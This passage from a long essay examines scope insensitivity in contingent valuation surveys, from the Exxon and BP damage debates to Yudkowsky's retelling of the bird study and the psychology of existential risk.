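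Carson also objects that people find it hard to imagine that they have already received and paid for something. He cites an experiment by Ian Bateman and colleagues in which students failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza, which they often bought. So people can fail the test outside surveys and with familiar goods. This weakens the argument that people who fail it have no preferences to measure, but it doesn't help a court much, because if the total depends on how researchers divide up the damage, each side in a lawsuit will prefer a different division.

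### Whether better surveys pass

Hanemann, who had worked with Carson on Alaska's study, defended the method in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (1994), which appeared in the same journal issue as Diamond and Hausman's article. He argued that critics used "embedding" for several different things, some of which economic theory predicts. He thought that only a failure of survey answers to vary with quantity would count against the method, and that careful surveys generally avoided this problem.

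To support this, Carson counted more than 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values for goods of different scope. Passive-use value was important in 19 of them. The few studies that clearly failed the scope test tended to have small samples or poor questionnaires, or to rely on telephone or shopping-mall surveys. Two of the strongest passes came from large face-to-face surveys, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and the other about the Kakadu Conservation Zone in Australia. In each survey, both groups heard the same description of the ecosystem and of how they would pay, and the group asked about the larger good valued it at almost twice as much as the other group valued the smaller one.

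Hanemann later repeated the bird study in a shopping mall, telling one group that 1 per cent of the bird population was at risk and another that 10 per cent was. Carson reports that the second group was willing to pay significantly more. This supports the objection that the original percentages hid the difference in scale, but it does not show that people would respond to the raw numbers of birds.

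Carson's count refutes the claim that survey respondents always ignore scope, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do. A study qualified if at least one comparison showed a significant difference at the 10 per cent level, even if others did not. In a Kentucky survey on the list, people valued saving all the state's horse farms less than saving three-quarters of them. Richard Ready, the survey's author, suggested that they did not believe anyone could save them all. He may well be right, but defenders of the method could explain away many such failures after the fact. Carson also has a professional stake in the method. Twenty years after the Alaska study, he disclosed that he still worked for government agencies on damage claims.

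### How much response is adequate

A statistically significant difference can still be far too small. Members of the NOAA panel later wrote that "plausible" would have been a better word than "adequate", as the economist John Whitehead (2024) recounts in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, but neither word specifies how large the difference should be.

In 2012 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train reviewed the published scope tests. A little over a third of the studies passed outright, and the rest failed or gave mixed results. They also argued that even a study that passed had to show a response of the right size, which only an adding-up test could establish. They found just three studies that made it possible to judge the size.

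Whitehead thinks their classification penalises full reporting. One of his papers counted as mixed because he had reported which statistical models showed a scope effect and which did not. Another counted as a pass, but the journal had printed only one model after a referee called such checks "nonsense". His account also casts doubt on counts that favour the method, including Carson's, because if journals prefer clean results, surveys will look more consistent than they are.

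Whitehead would judge plausibility by scope elasticity, but economic theory sets no minimum for it. A 2017 book critical of the method, funded almost entirely by BP, used 0.20 as the cutoff for a plausible response, a choice Whitehead considers questionable. At an elasticity of 0.20, a spill that did 100 times as much harm would lead to damages about 2.5 times as high. Some people would find that plausible and others would find it absurd, and a statistical test can't resolve their disagreement.

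Desvousges and colleagues singled out a 2009 survey by David Chapman and coauthors, part of a damage assessment for a river and lake in Oklahoma. One group had valued a larger improvement and another a smaller one. Desvousges and colleagues treated the difference between the two values as the value of the remaining improvement and judged it too small. Chapman and colleagues replied in 2016 that this misread their design, because they had run a scope test with two scenarios, and an adding-up test needs a third group to value the remaining improvement directly.

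By then the critics had run an adding-up test, with funding from BP. In 2015 they reported that one group would pay $201 for a whole improvement in river and lake quality, while the amounts that separate groups would pay for each of its four parts added up to $610. Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality"*, reproduced these figures but argued that the survey had not made people who valued a later part imagine that they already had, and had paid for, the earlier ones. If so, theory predicts that the parts will add up to more than the whole, though a threefold gap is a lot for substitution to explain.

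He also criticised the data. Only 172 people in an inexpensive online sample had voted on the whole improvement, at six different prices, and a larger share said yes at $80 (69 per cent) than at $45 (61 per cent). The critics' estimation method smooths out such reversals. When Whitehead estimated the values in three other ways, the data failed the adding-up test once and passed it twice.

Those passes mean little, because imprecise data make any difference hard to detect. Desvousges, Mathews and Train accused Whitehead of twelve mistakes, and he admits to one, which was checking whether two confidence intervals overlapped instead of testing the difference between the values. His corrected calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of $234 to $2,062 for the whole improvement. The sum of the parts, $1,114 by the same method, falls inside that interval, but the interval is so wide that almost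 any plausible figure would. The experiment is too noisy to be good evidence for either side. Whitehead isn't a neutral critic, since he worked for the State of Florida on its claim against BP. He also refereed the 2012 review and at first recommended rejecting it.

### After Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 revived the debate. In *From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) wrote that twenty years of research had persuaded him that the method was hopeless. He thought surveys still overstated what people would really pay and produced large gaps between willingness to pay and the compensation people would accept. He considered scope and embedding the hardest problems to solve, because respondents were "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Until researchers solved these problems, he wrote, the surveys should have "zero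 weight in public decision-making".

Courts could instead have experts estimate the cost of restoring an equivalent habitat. Carson objects that this approach has no direct connection with what the public values. Taken to an extreme, it would let a polluter destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and make up for them with prairie in Nebraska.

Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao assessed the method more favourably in *From Exxon to BP* (2012), published in the same journal issue. They noted that surveys worded like real ballot propositions had predicted the votes quite well. Whitehead and three coauthors replied to Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013). They claimed that dismissing the method was unwarranted, but not that they had settled the debate in its favour.

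The US government had meanwhile commissioned a national survey on the Gulf spill, which Richard Bishop and colleagues, including Carson and Hanemann, published in *Science* in 2017. Respondents voted on a one-time tax to prevent another such spill. One group read about a smaller set of injuries, and the other read about those injuries plus others, including harm to dolphins and deep-water corals. The average household would pay $136 to prevent the smaller set and $153 to prevent the larger. The larger figure implies a national total of about $17.2 billion. The survey passed its scope test, but people offered only about 12 per cent more for the longer list. Nobody can calculate an elasticity from that increase, because dolphins, corals and marshes have no common unit. A critic can call the increase too small, and a defender can reply that people cared most about the injuries on both lists.

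Official guidance mostly addresses whether values rise with scope, without specifying by how much. The US government's Circular A-4 of 2003, which the Trump administration reinstated in 2025, tells agencies that willingness to pay should be larger when people get more of a good, and recommends checking this both within and between respondents. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists insensitivity to scope as a potential limitation of the method, but presents both Hausman's verdict and the replies to it.

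Many researchers have also moved to choice experiments, in which each person chooses repeatedly between options that differ in quantity and price. Whitehead recalls that by the late 1990s almost everyone seemed to be switching. Choice experiments make quantity hard to overlook, but they do so by showing each respondent several sizes of the same good, a practice the NOAA panel had refused to accept.

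## From survey answers to existential risk

The bird study reached a second audience while economists were still arguing about how much response to scope is enough. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of advanced AI, retold it in a short essay called "Scope Insensitivity". He used it to argue that people who want to do good can't rely on their feelings to judge how much good they are doing.

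The essay opens with the mean sums people offered for the birds, then covers the Ontario lakes, the western wilderness areas, chlorinated drinking water, one of Baron and Greene's experiments, and a study of refugees and disease. Yudkowsky offers two explanations, valuation by prototype and the purchase of moral satisfaction. He describes the usual finding as a linear rise in WTP for an exponential rise in scope, so that each extra zero adds about the same few dollars. He concludes that anyone who wants to help others effectively should think with the part of the brain that handles "those unexciting inky zeroes on paper".

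His retelling is mostly faithful to Kahneman and his coauthors, but selective. He gives the bird figures correctly but leaves out the booklets' percentages, which made all three programmes sound small. He reports that people would pay 28 per cent more for all 57 wilderness areas than for one, while in Exxon's other wilderness data the amount nearly tripled. He cites Baron and Greene's finding that a tenfold change in lives saved had no effect, although their respondents were pricing each death separately. He doesn't mention the 30 or so studies in which people paid significantly more for a larger amount of the good.

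### The drinking-water figures

The essay overstates one ratio of risks by a factor of ten. Yudkowsky repeats Kahneman and colleagues' figures for chlorinated water, in which WTP rose from $3.78 to $15.23 as the risk rose 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. But the tables in Carson and Mitchell (2000), *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, give the two risks as 0.04 and 2.43 per 100,000. The original report, Mitchell and Carson (1986), *Valuing Drinking Water Risk Reductions Using the Contingent Valuation Method*, also uses deaths per 100,000. The larger risk was therefore about 61 times the smaller, and both were very small. The units are easy to confuse, and even the 2000 paper has "per thousand" by mistake in one passage.

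The correction changes the scope elasticity:

ln(15.23/3.78) / ln(2.43/0.04) = 1.394 / 4.107 ≈ 0.34.

With a 600-fold change it would be 0.22, so the mistake makes people look less responsive than they were.

The survey took place in 1985 in Herrin, a town of about 10,000 people in southern Illinois. Chlorine in drinking water forms trihalomethanes, weak carcinogens that may cause cancer 20 or 30 years later. Interviewers spent about half an hour with each of 237 people. Each person saw a "risk ladder" that placed the risks from trihalomethanes beside familiar ones, such as the risk of dying on a single airline flight. The interviewer then asked how large an increase in their annual water bill they would vote for to fund a filter. A random half of the sample valued three small reductions in risk, and the other half valued three larger ones.

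| Place on the respondent's list | Smaller set: deaths avoided per 100,000, mean WTP (share offering nothing) | Larger set | Elasticity between the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.04: $3.78 (87%) | 2.43: $15.23 (58%) | 0.34 |
| Middle | 0.43: $11.37 (66%) | 4.43: $26.25 (39%) | 0.36 |
| Highest | 1.33: $23.73 (42%) | 8.93: $44.27 (20%) | 0.33 |

Yudkowsky cites Carson and Mitchell (1995), *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, for the figures, but that paper reports a test that rejects insensitivity to scope. All three differences are significant at the 1 per cent level, and Carson lists the study among those that passed a scope test. After trimming extreme answers or removing confused respondents, Carson and Mitchell estimated elasticities between 0.36 and 0.63.

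Yudkowsky could still find support in the table. People offered $23.73 to avoid 1.33 deaths per 100,000 when that was the best option on their list, but others offered $15.23 to avoid 2.43 when that was the worst on theirs. Carson and Mitchell suspect that people were answering strategically, to push the town towards the option they preferred. We would also expect this pattern if people judged each quantity by comparing it with the others on their list.

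Most of the rise from $3.78 to $15.23 came from more people offering to pay anything. Dividing each mean by the share of people who offered something gives roughly $29 and $36. The $29 figure is based on only about 16 people, but the comparison suggests that those who offered something did not offer much more for the larger reduction.

In one of Carson and Mitchell's models, the implied value of preventing one death falls from $3.5 million for the smallest risk reduction to about $110,000 for the largest. They acknowledge that economic theory predicts a nearly proportional response for risks this small. The study therefore passes the scope test, but the response is far from proportional, which is why both sides can cite it. But the results don't fit Yudkowsky's rule about zeroes. Increasing the risk reduction from 0.04 to 0.43 added less than $8 to willingness to pay, while doubling it from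 4.43 to 8.93 added $18.

### Lives saved in large and small camps

The essay's last piece of evidence is *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, in which Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) started from Weber's law, a nineteenth-century finding about the senses. The law says that the smallest noticeable change in brightness or weight is a fixed percentage of the starting level, so people may notice an added candle in a dim room but not in a bright one. They proposed that saving a given number of lives likewise seems to matter less when more lives are at risk, and called this psychophysical numbing.

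In the summer of 1994, when cholera was killing Rwandan refugees in Zaire, researchers asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small developing country. Two of the programmes competing for money would each supply clean water and save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each with a transport programme and a jobs programme, but not with each other, on a scale from −6 to +6 on which positive numbers favoured the refugees. The programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20. The difference is statistically significant, but Yudkowsky's phrase "far higher support" overstates a gap of about two-thirds of a point on a 13-point scale.

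His phrase suits the second experiment better. Another 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive. The researchers left out those who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp. The rest still rated its benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send it 93 per cent of the time when the camp was small and 59 per cent when it was large.

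The number of lives saved was the same in both kinds of camp, so these results show that people respond to the share of victims saved, but not that they ignore the number. The closest thing to a scope test in the experiment was a variation in the planes' reliability, which the researchers added for another reason. Some planes were certain to work, which would save 1,500 lives, and others had a 60 per cent chance, which would save 900 on average. That difference raised the benefit rating only from 5.33 to 5.67, and the share of decisions to send the plane only from 74 to 78 per cent.

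In a third experiment, 165 students set the minimum number of lives that a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. Most set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Among these students, the median was 9,000 lives for a disease with 15,000 deaths a year and 100,000 for one with 290,000. This standard is strange because a treatment for the more common disease could save ten times as many people as an acceptable treatment for the rarer one and still not qualify.

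### From birds to extinction

In the 2008 chapter "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", Yudkowsky applied these findings to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He argued that no brain can feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral, so a rise from 10 million deaths to 100 million doesn't make people ten times as determined to prevent them.

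Yudkowsky separately suggested that extinction puts people into a different mode of thinking, because they know it from novels, films and prophecy and not from history. He reported from personal observation, not experiment, that people who would never hurt a child hear about a threat to everyone and reply that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Arithmetic might help if the problem is that feelings level off as numbers grow, but if people treat extinction as a story, they need a reminder, which Yudkowsky gave, that it includes the deaths of their own friends and family.

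Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar case in his 2014 essay "On Caring". He asked himself how much he would do to save one oiled bird, multiplied that by the number of birds in a large spill, and found that the result far exceeded anything he felt. He concluded that caring about the world means acting on that result, whether or not one ever has feelings to match.

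According to the combined argument, people's feelings about a disaster depend on an image of a victim and hardly at all on the number of victims, and their concern and effort depend on those feelings. Extinction differs from familiar disasters mainly in scale. The conclusion is that people will care too little about extinction and should use calculation to correct for this.

### Does feeling ignore the number?

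Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe another experiment in which the insensitivity seems less fixed than Yudkowsky's funeral comparison suggests. People's answers about the death tolls of wars grew as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war with nine times the deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the researchers presented the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional. An upper limit on emotion is therefore an unlikely explanation for the first result, because changing the units should not remove such a limit.

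The psychologist Christopher Olivola has a rival explanation, described in a British Academy article, that doesn't involve images. He thinks people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill few people, so small tolls are easier to tell apart than large ones. If he is right, a catastrophe that killed most of humanity would feel much the same as one that killed everyone, because both would exceed any toll people remember.

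Either way, a payment for distant birds is weak evidence about how people regard their own deaths and those of everyone they know. People can fear a global catastrophe because it would kill their children, without imagining eight billion deaths. The Herrin survey is more relevant because respondents were valuing their own household's safety along with their neighbours'. They responded to quantity far more than the mall shoppers did. Yet 87 per cent would pay nothing for the smallest reduction in risk. That may have been sensible, since interviewers had told them the authorities saw no cause for worry, but it shows that self-interest doesn't make people pay to remove every small risk. A terrified person may also do nothing about a global danger because one person's effort will barely change the odds, and more feeling would not solve that problem.

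### Does concern follow feeling?

The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued for this link most persistently. In *If I Look At The Mass*, he observes that people who go to great lengths to rescue one person become indifferent when the same person is one of many. He restates the point in *Valuing life* (2024). The chapter *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* states the link most strongly, claiming that information without emotion has no meaning and plays no part in decisions. If that were true, Soares's advice would be useless, because nobody could act on a calculation that didn't move them. Soares's argument needs the weaker claim that feeling usually guides concern but people can overrule it.

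Surveys about payment can't establish how much people care, either. A household that would give $80 to save either 2,000 birds or 200,000 may still believe that the second rescue matters far more, but have a tight budget or think of $80 as its fair share. A donor may also reason that $80 buys the same amount of netting however many birds are in danger. Baron's work limits how much these reasons can explain, since people also neglect quantity when they only rate importance. But rating scales have a ceiling too, so someone who gives one disaster 6 out of 6 can't rate another as a thousand times worse.

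Comparing options directly avoids some of these difficulties. After setting their minimum numbers of lives, the students in Fetherstonhaugh's third experiment ranked three treatments whose effects were shown side by side. One would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the last 20,000 of 290,000. The largest group of students now ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16 per cent by the share of people saved.

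Kahneman and colleagues found that comparison can also change which problem seems more important. They asked 100 museum visitors about damage to coral reefs and about multiple myeloma, a cancer that was becoming more common among the elderly. Visitors who saw a problem first, on its own, rated the importance of the reefs at 3.78 out of 6 and the cancer at 3.24. Those who saw it second rated the reefs at 3.62 and the cancer at 4.26. People apparently judge a lone problem against others of its kind, so the priority they give to human health affects their ratings only when they compare different kinds of problem. Similarly, someone who hears about human extinction on its own might rate it as one more alarming prediction. But Kahneman's work on endangered species suggests that comparison makes people notice quantity but not value things in proportion to it.

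### Is extinction mainly a matter of scale?

The largest disasters in recorded history killed tens of millions of people. Extinction today would kill about eight billion. Many writers on existential risk also count everyone who would otherwise have lived later, which makes the loss vastly greater. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history.

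Whether the loss from extinction grows with the number of future people depends on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing overall, so each happy life that never happens is a loss. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is then terrible for those who die, but the absence of later generations adds no further harm, because people who never exist miss nothing. These views have trouble explaining why it is wrong to ruin the climate if doing so also changes who is born, since the people living in the ruined world would not otherwise have existed. On an average view, the number of people doesn't matter in itself, only how well their lives go on average. Someone who holds a person-affecting or average view can understand how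 many people the future might contain and still deny that the loss is proportional to that number.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested ordinary people's judgments in "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019). They adapted Parfit's comparison, asking people to consider no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or the one between 80 and 100 per cent. They counted people as finding extinction uniquely bad if they chose the second. Americans answered one of five versions:

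| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Standard question | 23% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% |
| Nobody dies, but 80 or 100 per cent of people can no longer have children | 47% |
| A prompt to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors would go on to a very long and much better future | 77% |

Someone who counted deaths correctly would give the majority's answer, so the 23 per cent need not be a sign of scope neglect. Killing 80 per cent of eight billion people means 6.4 billion deaths, four times the 1.6 billion added by killing the rest. In the other versions of the question, a reminder about the long term doubled the 23 per cent share, and the promise of a good future more than tripled it. This suggests that people given the standard version were thinking about immediate deaths and leaving out the future, which is how Schubert and his coauthors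 interpret the results. Better arithmetic would not have changed the majority's answer unless people had first decided to count future generations.

The refugee experiments also complicate any prediction that people will care too little about existential risk. Jenni and Loewenstein found that people care more about identified victims mainly because a high proportion of those at risk can be saved. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* calls this sensitivity to the share saved "proportion dominance". Preventing extinction saves everyone at risk, so this evidence suggests it should appeal to people strongly. But a single donation would lower the risk only slightly, and could seem as futile as sending one plane to a camp of 250,000 refugees.

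A later survey by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, "How Important Is the End of Humanity?", gives better evidence that concern falls short. Its American respondents wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. But the median respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and thought it would have to be about 30 per cent before prevention became the very highest priority. A 5 per cent chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent, on average, to 400 million deaths, several times the toll of the Second World War, without counting anyone not yet born. Respondents may have doubted that more money would help, which would be a good reason to put other problems first. Otherwise, their priorities are hard to reconcile with their own estimate.

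Calculation could expose that kind of inconsistency, but it requires more than the number of victims. Soares could multiply by the number of birds because he knew roughly what it takes to clean one. To compare a donation for preventing extinction with one for treating disease, a donor has to estimate how much the money would lower the risk. If that estimate is 1,000 times too high, the calculated benefit will be too high by the same factor.
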